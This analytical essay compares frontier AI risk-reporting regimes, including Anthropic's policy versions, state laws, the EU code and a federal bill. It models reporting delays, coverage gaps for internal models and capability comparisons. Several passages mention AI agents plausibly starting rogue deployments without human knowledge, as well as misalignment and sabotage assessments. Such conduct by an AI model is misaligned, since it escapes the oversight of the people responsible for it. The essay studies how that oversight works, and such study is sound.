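Anthropic's teams also felt rushed by scheduled reporting, which weakens the argument that a schedule will spare safety staff the haste of a product release. The quarterly summaries in California and New York could cause the same problem if companies tried to produce a new, thorough assessment each time. A short summary of work already under way should be easier to manage, but it would give officials less information.

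Version 2.0 also introduced reports on capabilities and safeguards, so that decision-makers could see the evidence in one place. In March 2025, version 2.1 added a weapons threshold and split the threshold for automated research in two. In May, version 2.2 narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and promised a public risk report every three to six months. The report had to cover all publicly deployed models at the time of publication, along with internal models that could pose significant additional risks. Four revisions followed in under five months:

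- Version 3.1, on 2 April, clarified the threshold for automated research and changed how the company uses internal feedback on its risk reports. It also stated that Anthropic could still pause development when the policy did not require it to.
- Version 3.2, on 29 April, gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company. The Trust can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewers.
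- Version 3.3, on 26 May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and the rules for off-cycle updates.
- Version 3.4, on 8 July, introduced the coverage date and required Anthropic to disclose, at a high level, where it had redacted the public report. It also reduced the guaranteed internal readership of the fully unredacted version from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

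Most of these changes clarify the policy or add a check, but the new rules for off-cycle updates may have made it easier for small changes between models to add up unnoticed. Under version 3.0, Anthropic compared a newly released model with those in its most recent risk report, whereas under version 3.4 it compares the model with every model whose relevant risks it has analysed in public, including in a system card. After a series of modest releases with system cards, the newest model could therefore differ greatly from those in the last risk report without any release having required an off-cycle update. The system cards would still contain the results, and the next periodic report would have to bring them together.

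Anthropic introduced the coverage date shortly before its second risk report, which it published five weeks after version 3.4 took effect. The company wanted to hold these reports to a higher standard than system cards without having to add very recent developments at short notice. It published the first report on 24 February and the second on 14 August, ten days before its six-month limit. The next report is due by mid-February 2027.

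The policy imposes no fine if Anthropic misses that date. The company commissions an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and the company updates its board quarterly on these reports. But the board can change the policy, including the reporting interval, after consulting the Trust. Anthropic only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed.

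State law may still apply to what Anthropic writes in a voluntary report. California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including in documents it does not require. A dishonest risk report could therefore expose the company to a penalty, at least if the statement concerned a risk that meets the law's definition. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate framework, so a late or missing risk report would not obviously break the law.

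### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Some of Anthropic's competitors have also promised recurring reports, but to a regulator. OpenAI and Google, the parent of Google DeepMind, have signed the EU code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the six-month rule. All three have therefore agreed to keep the AI Office up to date on their most capable models on the market, subject to the exceptions.

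The article does not list Meta among the code's American signatories. Meta could show compliance with the AI Act by other means, but it has not taken on the code's six-month interval by signing. California's law applies regardless of voluntary commitments, so any of these companies that meets the computing and revenue thresholds must submit internal-use summaries to the state. Neither the EU code's updates nor California's summaries give the public a scheduled report comparable to Anthropic's.

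### Federal proposals

The US government considered quarterly reporting before any of these states required it. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring companies to report each quarter on their training activities, security and safety test results if they were training models with more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to do so within six months. The proposal was based on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the rule never took effect.

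A more recent bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bring back federal oversight with wider powers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes three tiers of developer, all starting from the same 10²⁶ threshold. A large frontier developer would have gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, measured with its affiliates over the preceding 36 months. A very large one would have $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The spending test would cover a company that invests heavily before it has much revenue, which the states' revenue thresholds could miss. The text of the bill, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*, counts spending on training, modification, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for it.

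Large developers would have to undergo an annual compliance audit and publish a redacted version of the result. They would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use, though Trahan's office gives no interval for these reports in its summary. Each very large developer would have to retain a federally licensed verifier for continuing assessment. The verifier could see unredacted material at any time and would have 72 hours to refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

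The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. The bill would largely meet the demands ARI made in criticising SB 53, including the one for emergency powers. It would also impose civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that was 30 days late with a required document could therefore face a maximum of $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

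The bill has a drawback for supporters of the state laws, because it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in this area. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. SB 53 itself gives way to federal law where the two conflict. If Congress displaced the quarterly summaries, the federal requirement that replaced them would determine how often developers report on internal use.

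### What period a report has to cover

California and New York require a summary every three months, but neither state's law states that the summary must cover the preceding three months. The FRONTIER Act uses its 36-month period only to measure a company's size, not to define the period a report must cover.

Anthropic's policy comes closest to setting an explicit lookback period. Each review covers the time since the previous report, so the period varies with the gap between reports. The EU code sets a fixed, forward-looking period. A Model Report must describe in general terms how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months.

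The table compares the recurring duties and where each stood at the end of 2026.

| Regime | Who it covers | Recurring duty | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Summary of internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
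| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models with a link to the state | Same summary; the state must agree to any other schedule | DIGIT, in confidence | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers above a computing threshold and $500 million in revenue | Independent compliance audit every year | State agency and attorney general; redacted version for the public | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
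| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Updated Model Report at least every six months for the most capable marketed models, with exceptions | AI Office | None in the code; up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million under the AI Act | Voluntary code; enforcement of the act since August 2026 |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Anthropic | Risk report every three to six months | The public, with redactions; fuller versions for staff, board and Trust | None | In effect since 8 July 2026 |
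| FRONTIER Act | Large developers, by computing power, revenue and AI spending | Annual compliance audit; continuing outside assessment for very large developers | Commerce Department, attorney general and participating states; redacted audit for the public | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for violating an emergency order | Proposed |

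## Reporting windows: coverage dates, lookback periods and delay

A developer that reports every six months can take longer than six months to tell the public about a new model. Under Anthropic's current policy the wait can reach about seven. The delay depends on four parts of a timing rule, which Anthropic sets as follows in version 3.4 of the policy:

- Interval: a risk report every three to six months.
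- Coverage date: no more than 30 days before publication.
- Lookback: a review of the time since the previous report.
- Off-cycle trigger: the release of a significantly more capable model, or a determination that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than any model Anthropic has analysed in public. In the second case the extra analysis is due within 30 days.

Anthropic may include information from after the coverage date in a report, but it guarantees completeness only up to that date. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the August rise in its estimate of misalignment risk to recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. These presumably include the three cases that the company made public on 30 July, two weeks after the 15 July coverage date. If Anthropic had ignored everything after 15 July,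 its rating might have been out of date when it was published. But readers cannot assume that the report mentions everything else of importance from the 30 days between the coverage date and publication.

The lag between coverage date and publication gives authors time to check their work and get comments. The ten-week lag in the 2025 pilot was partly because Anthropic sent its main draft to reviewers and made changes in response. A 30-day limit makes a report more current but leaves less time for outside review before publication. Even 30 days may be too long for some readers; thezvi comments that a month would have been fine a year earlier but now "seems like quite a while".

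### The longest delay

Let T be the interval between two publications and L the publication lag. Suppose a developer deploys a model just after a coverage date. The report it is preparing comes out L days later and does not have to mention the model. The next report comes out T days after that, so the model may first appear in a scheduled report after a delay of

T + L.

With a six-month interval of about 183 days and a lag of 30 days, the longest delay is 213 days. For example, based on the dates of Anthropic's second report, a model that the company deployed on 16 July 2026, the day after the coverage date, might not appear in a scheduled report until the deadline of 14 February 2027, 213 days later. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after 15 July, so the August report did not have to cover it.

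Most models would be reported sooner than this. A model deployed on the coverage date is reported after L days, and if deployments are spread evenly over the year, the average delay is L + T/2, or about 122 days under Anthropic's rule. Shortening the lag by one day therefore reduces the average delay as much as shortening the interval by two days. The worst-case delay falls by one day for each day cut from either the lag or the interval.

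How much these delays matter depends on the speed of progress. Suppose some measure of capability, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own, doubles every d days. During the longest delay it grows by a factor of

2^((T + L)/d).

If d is 122 days, or about four months, the measure grows by a factor of about 3.4 in 213 days. With a quarterly report and the same lag, the longest delay is 121 days, and the measure roughly doubles in that time. The last column of the table shows the growth if progress is twice as fast.

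| Interval and lag | Longest delay | Growth if capability doubles every 122 days | Growth if it doubles every 61 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months, 30-day lag | 213 days | 3.4 times | 11 times |
| Six months, no lag | 183 days | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| Three months, 30-day lag | 121 days | 2.0 times | 4.0 times |
| Three months, no lag | 91 days | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |

These factors describe how much models may have improved since the last complete account of them. They don't measure risk directly, since a model that can handle tasks three times as long isn't necessarily three times as dangerous. Progress is also uneven, and a company may go several months without deploying a much better model.

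Under the February policy, Anthropic had to cover public models up to the day of publication, which limited the delay for those models to 183 days. The coverage date lengthened that maximum by as much as 30 days.

Readers who want an outside opinion wait longer. On 8 May, METR published its review of the February report's chapter on automated research, 73 days after the report. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review of the August report's misalignment chapter 67 days after that report. If a review takes 67 days, a model that just misses a coverage date could go 280 days before a review of a scheduled report covers it.

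A company may have announced a better model by the time an outside review of its risk report is published. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview a month before METR published the review. METR also expected Anthropic to revise the public text of the February chapter. Such revisions can correct a report, but unless the company dates them clearly, readers may struggle to tell what evidence it had when it reached its original conclusion.

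### What the off-cycle rule repairs

Claude Mythos Preview also illustrates why a company needs to be able to report between scheduled dates. In its system card, Anthropic described the model's benchmark results as a "striking leap", and thezvi considers the improvement over Opus 4.6 equivalent to several release cycles. The February report was 42 days old when Anthropic published the system card and a separate analysis of alignment risk on 7 April. Without these documents, readers relying on scheduled reports would have waited 129 days, until 14 August, for an account of the model's risks.

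Anthropic described the separate analysis as part of implementing the third version of its policy. An off-cycle analysis is narrower than a full report. It has to discuss one model's risks and how they change earlier conclusions, but does not have to review the company's other safeguards or past decisions, or weigh the overall risks against the benefits.

For public models, the extra analysis is due when Anthropic releases the model. For internal models, Anthropic has 30 days from when it determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks, rather than from when staff start using it. If Anthropic determines this on the first day of use, the public gets the analysis within 30 days. A measure that doubles every 122 days grows by about a fifth in that time. If Anthropic takes 90 days to decide, the analysis may not appear until day 120, about as late as under a quarterly report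 with a 30-day lag.

A scheduled report must cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined by publication that the model poses significantly greater risks than models in a prior report, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination. T + L therefore limits the delay for public models that stay in use, but not for internal models. Suppose staff start using a model just after one coverage date, and Anthropic determines the day after the next report comes out that the model is significantly riskier. Anthropic would then have another 30 days to publish its analysis, which could appear about 244 days after the first use. A later determination would lengthen the delay.

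Two things partly remedy this. Anthropic says its scheduled reports will at least include internal models deployed for large-scale, fully autonomous research, which limits its discretion over perhaps the most worrying models. However, the off-cycle rule does not repeat this minimum. Anthropic's August report also has a section on a review process before internal deployment. If the company decided during that review whether a model was significantly riskier, the 30 days would begin at about the same time as internal use.

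A stricter rule could set the deadline from the model's first use, or give the company a fixed number of days to decide. The argument for Anthropic's approach is that a developer cannot explain a difference in risk before finding one, and some of the evidence comes from watching staff use the model. A deadline of, for example, 30 days for the decision and 30 more for the analysis would allow for this, limit the total to 60 days, and give the company a reason to finish its tests.

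Another limitation of the off-cycle triggers is that they apply only to new models. If an existing model's safeguards fail seriously, Anthropic's policy does not require an extra analysis, and the company can generally leave the failure to a later risk report. The Next Web reports that contractors' chats lacked classifiers until April and that Anthropic disclosed this in August. The EU code handles such cases better, because a serious incident or near miss can require a developer to update its Model Report. A similar trigger in Anthropic's policy could have brought the disclosure forward by months, although no trigger would have helped while the company was unaware of the problem.

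### Models that come and go between coverage dates

Suppose Anthropic's staff start using a powerful internal model on 1 September 2026 and stop on 1 December. The August report covers models as of 15 July. If the next report has a coverage date of 15 January 2027, the model is not in use on either coverage date.

This could matter even though the model is no longer in use, because the damage from any sabotage could outlast it. The company might also have withdrawn the model because of something alarming, which readers would want to know about. Short-lived internal models may be fairly common, since Anthropic trains many exploratory models it does not intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Most of these probably pose no unusual risk, and some may never reach wider internal use.

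The main scope rule in version 3.4 does not cover the model withdrawn six weeks before the coverage date. Anthropic defines "in-scope models" as public models and riskier internal models that are deployed as of that date.

Read literally, the lookback leaves out a model that staff used from September to December. Anthropic promises to review decisions to deploy in-scope models internally that a risk report would not otherwise examine "because they happened in between Risk Reports", which seems to describe this case. But a model is in scope only if it is in use on the coverage date.

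The literal reading is defensible because the lookback would still serve a purpose. If staff started using a model in September and still used it in January, the main part of the report would assess the model's current risks, and the lookback would examine whether the September decision had been reasonable. But the clause seems intended to prevent important decisions from escaping review because of their timing, and a company that took this purpose seriously would include the withdrawn model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes judgment calls about what the policy means, would probably make the choice.

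The ambiguity seems to have grown when Anthropic introduced the coverage date. In February, Anthropic attached a date to the public models in a report but not to the internal ones, which made it easier to argue that a withdrawn internal model was in scope and that the lookback had to cover it. Anthropic did not mention narrowing the lookback when it explained the July change, so the added ambiguity may well have been a drafting accident.

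The off-cycle rule covers some withdrawn models. If Anthropic determined in October that the model posed significantly greater risks, it would have to produce an analysis in November, while the model was still in use. If it reached that conclusion only after 1 December, it might argue that it no longer had "an internally deployed model" to report. A model slightly below the threshold would not trigger an analysis at all. Anthropic would still have to mention noteworthy changes in safeguards in the lookback, including any made for this model, but it would not have to give a full account of the model.

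If Anthropic released a public model and withdrew it between coverage dates, there would normally be a system card for it. However, the lookback on deployment decisions mentions only internal deployment, so it is unclear whether the company would have to revisit the release in its next report.

It is also unclear when each lookback starts. Anthropic promises to review changes from its previous report over "the relevant period" but doesn't define that period. If the next lookback started when Anthropic published the August report, it would miss the preceding 30 days, for which the August report did not guarantee completeness. It would make more sense for each lookback to run from one coverage date to the next. Anthropic could solve both problems by defining the reporting window this way and including every model that met the risk test and was in use at any time in the window.

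### Snapshots and windows

A report covers the models in use on its coverage date, so its writers know which models to test and which safeguards to describe. But a company that chooses its own dates could schedule a risky deployment to fall between coverage dates. Anthropic has considerable freedom over its dates, since it can publish at any point between three and six months after the previous report and choose a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. There is no public evidence that it has used this freedom to avoid disclosure.

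METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), its first assessment of several companies, covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a window from 16 February to 16 March. METR published it on 19 May, 64 days after the window closed and 92 days after it opened. The delay may reflect the work of dealing with four companies, each of which had to approve the disclosure of its non-public information.

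METR confined its conclusion to that period. It judged that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the coming months, and some of that increase might already have occurred by the time the report came out in May.

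A reporting window is more likely than a single coverage date to capture a short internal deployment. Suppose staff use an internal model for m days, coverage dates are T days apart, and the timing of the deployment is unrelated to the schedule. If m is shorter than T, the chance that the model is in use on a coverage date is m/T, or about 16 percent for a 30-day deployment and a six-month interval. With a window of W days, the chance of overlap is (m + W)/T, up to a maximum of 100 percent. A four-week window like METR's would raise the chance in this example to about 32 percent. If the windows join end to end, every deployment overlaps with at least one of them.

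No other window adjoined METR's. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, so both exercises could miss models deployed and withdrawn between mid-March and the next one. METR also asked each company for its most capable internal models at the time of the assessment, so it did not necessarily test every model that staff used during the window.

Continuous windows also make more work for the company. To assess a withdrawn model properly, it has to keep the model's test results, records of what the model did, and perhaps the model itself. A reasonable compromise would be to assess current models fully as of the coverage date and list any others that staff had used since the previous coverage date, briefly explaining why the company withdrew them and whether anything went wrong. Anthropic's lookback already has most of the structure for this.

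### Fixed dates, event triggers and faster progress

Outsiders can easily enforce fixed dates, at least through publicity. For example, anyone will be able to see on 15 February 2027 whether Anthropic has published its next report. Event triggers lead to faster reporting when they work, but they rely on the company to notice the event and judge it important enough. Nobody outside Anthropic can see whether it determined in October that an internal model was significantly riskier, or should have done so. A series of small changes may also never set off a trigger, whereas a report on a fixed schedule would eventually cover them.

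A developer can also tie reports to progress. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy did this for testing, with its fourfold-compute trigger and six-month limit. Version 3.4 illustrates normal progress as a ninefold increase in effective compute each year. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes about 230 days, so the six-month limit would usually come first. Anthropic explains that doubling the rate of progress would mean about an 81-fold yearly increase, since two years' growth would happen in one. A fourfold increase would then take only about 115 days, and the company would have to test sooner under the same rule.

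That makes a progress trigger attractive when nobody knows how fast AI will advance. But the company has to measure progress correctly, and outsiders have little way to check the measurement. The best design probably combines a fixed deadline for each report with triggers for anything that can't wait. Anthropic's policy has this basic design. Its main faults are that it sets no deadline for determinations and has no trigger for failed safeguards, and both would be fairly simple to fix.

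The formula for the longest delay also shows how much the interval should shrink as progress speeds up. Suppose capability should no more than double before a new model appears in a report. Then T + L must not exceed the doubling time d, so the longest acceptable interval is d − L. With a doubling time of 122 days and a lag of 30 days, that is 92 days, or about a quarter of a year. If the doubling time halves to 61 days, the interval has to fall by two thirds, to 31 days, because the lag stays the same. At a doubling time of 30 days, no schedule would be frequent enough, because the lag alone is as long as the doubling time.

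A company could hardly produce a 186-page risk report every month, since even quarterly testing strained Anthropic's teams. More frequent reports would have to be less detailed. They might list new models, major test results and changes in safeguards, while the full argument about risk appeared less often. Companies could probably automate some of this, but they would then have to check the automated system too.

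Developers could also write reports that stay valid for longer. Anthropic wants its risk reports to stay applicable for several months, but thezvi notes that the August assessment of misalignment covers risks only from present models, including the internal Model 2, and he would like it to project the risks from future models as well. A developer could state how much more capable a model would have to become before the present safety argument failed, and what evidence would show that this had happened. If capability doubled every 122 days, the argument would have to allow for capability growing by a factor of about 3.4 to remain valid until Anthropic had to cover a new public model in its next scheduled report.

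## Which models are covered and how their capabilities are compared

A developer has to decide which models to count and how to measure the differences between them before it can tell whether an earlier safety argument still applies to a new model. Current rules leave most of these decisions to developers. Anthropic compares a new model with those it has already analysed, the EU code allows comparison with a single reference model, and OpenAI compares models with fixed descriptions of dangerous capabilities.

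### What brings a model into a report

Anthropic must cover every public model in its risk reports, but an internal model only if it determines that the model's potential risks from misalignment or automated research "significantly exceed" those of models in a prior risk report. The test excludes help with weapons, so the company could leave out an internal model that was unusually good at biology but no better at research. Leaving it out makes some sense while only staff can use the model, although someone could still steal it.

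Anthropic has changed the baseline for internal models since February. In version 3.0 of its policy, which GovAI quotes, it compared them with its public models. In version 3.4 it compares them with models in a prior report, which may also be internal. The change could affect whether a new model is covered. An X user's figures in 凤凰网's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), a Chinese news article, give Mythos 5 a score of 161.29 on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many tests into one number, and the internal Model 2 a score of 162.79. Suppose four points counted as significant and Anthropic then built an internal model that scored 166, which is 4.7 points above Mythos 5 but only 3.2 above Model 2. If Mythos 5 were still the best public model, the report would cover the new model under the old rule but might not under the new one.

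The phrase "a prior Risk Report" is also ambiguous. If comparison with any earlier report is enough, Anthropic can use February's, whose strongest model was Opus 4.6, and almost every new internal model qualifies for inclusion. If the phrase means all earlier reports, the next report doesn't have to cover Model 2, even if staff still use it heavily, because it can't exceed its own risks. Anthropic probably didn't intend to exclude such a model, and the policy lets it include extra models voluntarily.

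A model can be in scope and still get little attention. Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. In the August report, Anthropic focuses its misalignment chapter on Mythos 5 and Model 2 and gives the other models about a page. That is reasonable if the strongest models are the most dangerous, but an older model may have weaker safeguards than its successor.

It isn't always obvious what counts as one model, either. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but when Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity task, the older Opus 4.8 takes over. Anthropic therefore found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks, while Mythos 5 scored far higher. A score for "the model" could refer to either Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The EU code uses "model" to mean all the versions that together create the risk, including advanced versions with few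 or no safeguards. But when a company compares two models, it has to compare single versions.

### Anthropic's "significantly more capable"

Anthropic decides, without needing outside agreement, whether a newly released model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed publicly and so needs an off-cycle analysis. Its Responsible Scaling Officer settles doubtful cases.

The policy doesn't name a test or define "significantly" with a number. Anthropic's earlier policy was more specific and included a sixfold buffer, meant to keep a tested model well short of a dangerous threshold. Anthropic dropped the buffer after finding that its methods could not support such confident predictions. By February 2026 it had also described its assessments of one research threshold as "more subjective than we would like".

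Evidence about a model's capabilities can conflict. Besides its index, Anthropic uses CoBench, a test made up of real research tasks from inside the company. Anthropic's human researchers succeed on these tasks 85 percent of the time.

| Model | Capability index | CoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 158.91 | 54.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.29 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 (internal) | 162.79 | 62.8% |

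Mythos 5 scores higher than Mythos Preview on the index but lower on CoBench, the research test. Model 2 leads Mythos 5 by only 1.5 points on the index, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress, but by 12.5 percentage points on CoBench. He suspects that Anthropic didn't give Model 2 many general skills because it built the model for internal work. The CoBench result seems more relevant to a report on automated research, and a company that relied only on its index could miss a significant change.

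This test can also miss small steps, since each system card can raise the baseline for the next model. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as "only modestly above" Mythos Preview on cyber tasks, and wrote that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 "meet or exceed" Mythos 5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi described the next version as moderately more capable again. On the index, the step from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 is 2.4 points, and the step from Mythos 5 to Model 2 is 1.5. If three points were significant, neither step would count, although together they total 3.9.

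A fixed baseline avoids this. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities. Small improvements over Opus 4.5 would eventually add up to a clear difference. The drawback is the workload, since Anthropic would then have to write a report for every better frontier model, even one barely different from the last. A compromise would be to return to the February rule, which kept the baseline fixed between full risk reports.

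### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU code

Under the EU code's exception for "similarly safe or safer" models, a company whose model passes the comparison with a reference model can skip independent outside testing and the published summary of its Model Report, as well as the six-month update. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller models, it shouldn't need to repeat all the work for them.

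The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the relevant part of the code, sets out the conditions for a reference model. The model must have undergone a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. Models that companies put on the market before the code was published can also qualify. In both cases, the company must know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

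The company must then show three things about the newer model, for each risk separately:

- It can foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The company may disregard negligible differences, and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
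- There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

The company makes this judgment itself, but must justify it to the AI Office in the Model Report and leave a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error. If the reference model later loses that status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

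The code does more than Anthropic's policy to keep small capability gains from adding up without a full assessment. Suppose a company fully assesses model A and then uses it as the reference for a slightly more capable model B. If the company skipped parts of the assessment for B, it can't use B as the reference for model C and has to compare C with A instead. That comparison covers the gains from both steps.

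A stronger model could still pass the comparison if the benchmarks are old. If A and C both score 98 percent on a test, the scores can't show whether C is much more capable. The requirement for up-to-date benchmarks should prevent this. The condition about known differences should too, but only if the company notices the difference by some other means.

### High, Critical and other fixed thresholds

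OpenAI's framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, has two capability thresholds for each area of risk it tracks. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing routes, and OpenAI must have safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of harm by a new route with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. For biological and chemical weapons, High means the model gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat. Critical means the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could itself carry out the whole process without human intervention if connected to the right equipment.

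OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. If it used the latest chatbots as the baseline, each new model might seem to add very little, and the comparisons would never show the total increase since 2021. Google DeepMind similarly uses a world without generative AI as its baseline when it assesses weapons risks.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models behind the company's thresholds. OpenAI's tests are meant to detect when a model reaches a threshold, but the thresholds are verbal descriptions, so someone still has to decide whether a given score means the model has reached one.

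Small improvements will eventually cross a fixed threshold, but they can add up to a lot before then, and a model can become far more dangerous within the High band without changing category. More levels would help. Microsoft has four, from low to critical, and the EU code requires at least one risk tier that the model hasn't reached yet.

When it's unclear whether a new model has crossed a threshold, the company may also conclude each time that it hasn't. In one of Anthropic's biology exercises, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. thezvi agreed that Mythos 5.2 didn't cross the threshold for novel weapons, but complained that nobody knew how much higher the estimate would have to be for a model to cross it. Anthropic could address this by publishing, before it tests a model, the results that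 would lead it to conclude that the model had crossed the threshold.

Companies can also change a threshold. In July, Anthropic clarified that its automated-research threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research while overall progress stayed constant or slowed. The company has an argument for this, since there may then be no reason to expect progress to accelerate rapidly. But readers can't compare a "not crossed" result under one definition with the same result under another. A developer that changes a threshold could give the result under both versions for at least one report.

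### A worked example: GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5

All of these tests need measurements that are comparable across reports. One of the best-known measures of general ability is METR's task horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5 (interval 117 to 480) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (interval 170 to 729).

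Opus 4.5's horizon is about 1.5 times as long. The intervals share the whole range from 170 to 480 minutes, but this overlap doesn't settle whether the models really differ. For that, readers need the uncertainty in the ratio between them. If these are 95 percent intervals and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the standard errors of the two log-horizons are about s₁ = 0.36 and s₂ = 0.37. The standard error of the difference is

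s = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂),

where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and s is about 0.52. The ratio could then be anywhere from about 0.5 to 4.1, and there is roughly a 78 percent chance that Opus 4.5 has the longer horizon.

But the errors are probably not independent. If both models attempted the same tasks, an unusually easy batch would raise both scores. If the correlation were 0.8, for illustration, s would fall to about 0.23, the range would narrow to between 0.95 and 2.4, and the chance that Opus 4.5 is ahead would rise to about 96 percent. The published intervals are the same in both cases, so readers can't use them to work out the interval for the difference. A developer that tests two models on the same tasks should therefore publish that interval too. If it changes the tasks between reports, it loses much of this precision.

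### When the measure changes

In March 2026 METR corrected its modelling in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent. Suppose Opus 4.5's horizon had fallen by the full amount, from the January figure of 320 minutes to 256, and a new model then measured 300 minutes by the corrected method. The new model would be 17 percent better than Opus 4.5 by the corrected figure, but would seem 6 percent worse if compared with the January one. A developer can avoid this error by recalculating its old scores whenever the method changes.

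Recalculation doesn't help when a test is too easy. By May, METR had put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic said in August that it was less confident than before in its assessment of automated research, partly because its most concrete task-based evaluations could no longer register improvements. Reports should present a score at the limit of a test as a lower bound. Developers should start using a harder test before models reach the limit of the old one, so that at least one model has taken both.

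The test harness, the software that connects a model to a task and manages its tools and memory, can also change a score substantially. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize Foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. If one report used the standard harness and the next used the other, readers could see a 37-point gain even though the model had not changed.

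Both figures are useful, because the standard harness makes comparisons between models fairer, while the more helpful one may come closer to what a determined user could achieve. Elicitation, or drawing out a model's full ability, creates the same conflict between fair comparison and realism. The EU code requires companies to use state-of-the-art elicitation and at least match the methods of people who might misuse the model. Those methods improve, so a company that complies will keep changing its test conditions. It could serve both aims by testing each new model twice, once under the previous report's conditions and once with its best current methods. Ideally, it would also retest the old model with the new methods to show how much of the gain came from the model.

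The code already requires some of what readers would need. Companies must explain how they ran and scored each evaluation and how the results compare across model versions, test settings and, where applicable, human baselines. They must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It would help if public reports also identified the exact version tested. thezvi reports that METR tested an early version of an Anthropic model that was stronger at AI research than the Mythos 5.2 that customers later received.

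### What a combined index adds and loses

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. It uses the available results to estimate an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each benchmark. The index can compare models tested on different benchmarks, provided enough other results link them. It can also still be used after one benchmark becomes too easy, as long as harder ones replace it.

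Anthropic's version uses the same approach but includes some internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, forecastingaifutures notes that Anthropic may also optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores.

An index can hide which ability has improved, as Model 2's large gain on research tasks shows. It can also seem more precise than it is. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Anthropic's estimates of how much its progress had sped up by the time of Mythos Preview. The estimates use the same data but depend on which model is taken as the point where the trend changes. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.86 times) if that model is Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year (4.28 times) if it is Opus 4.6.

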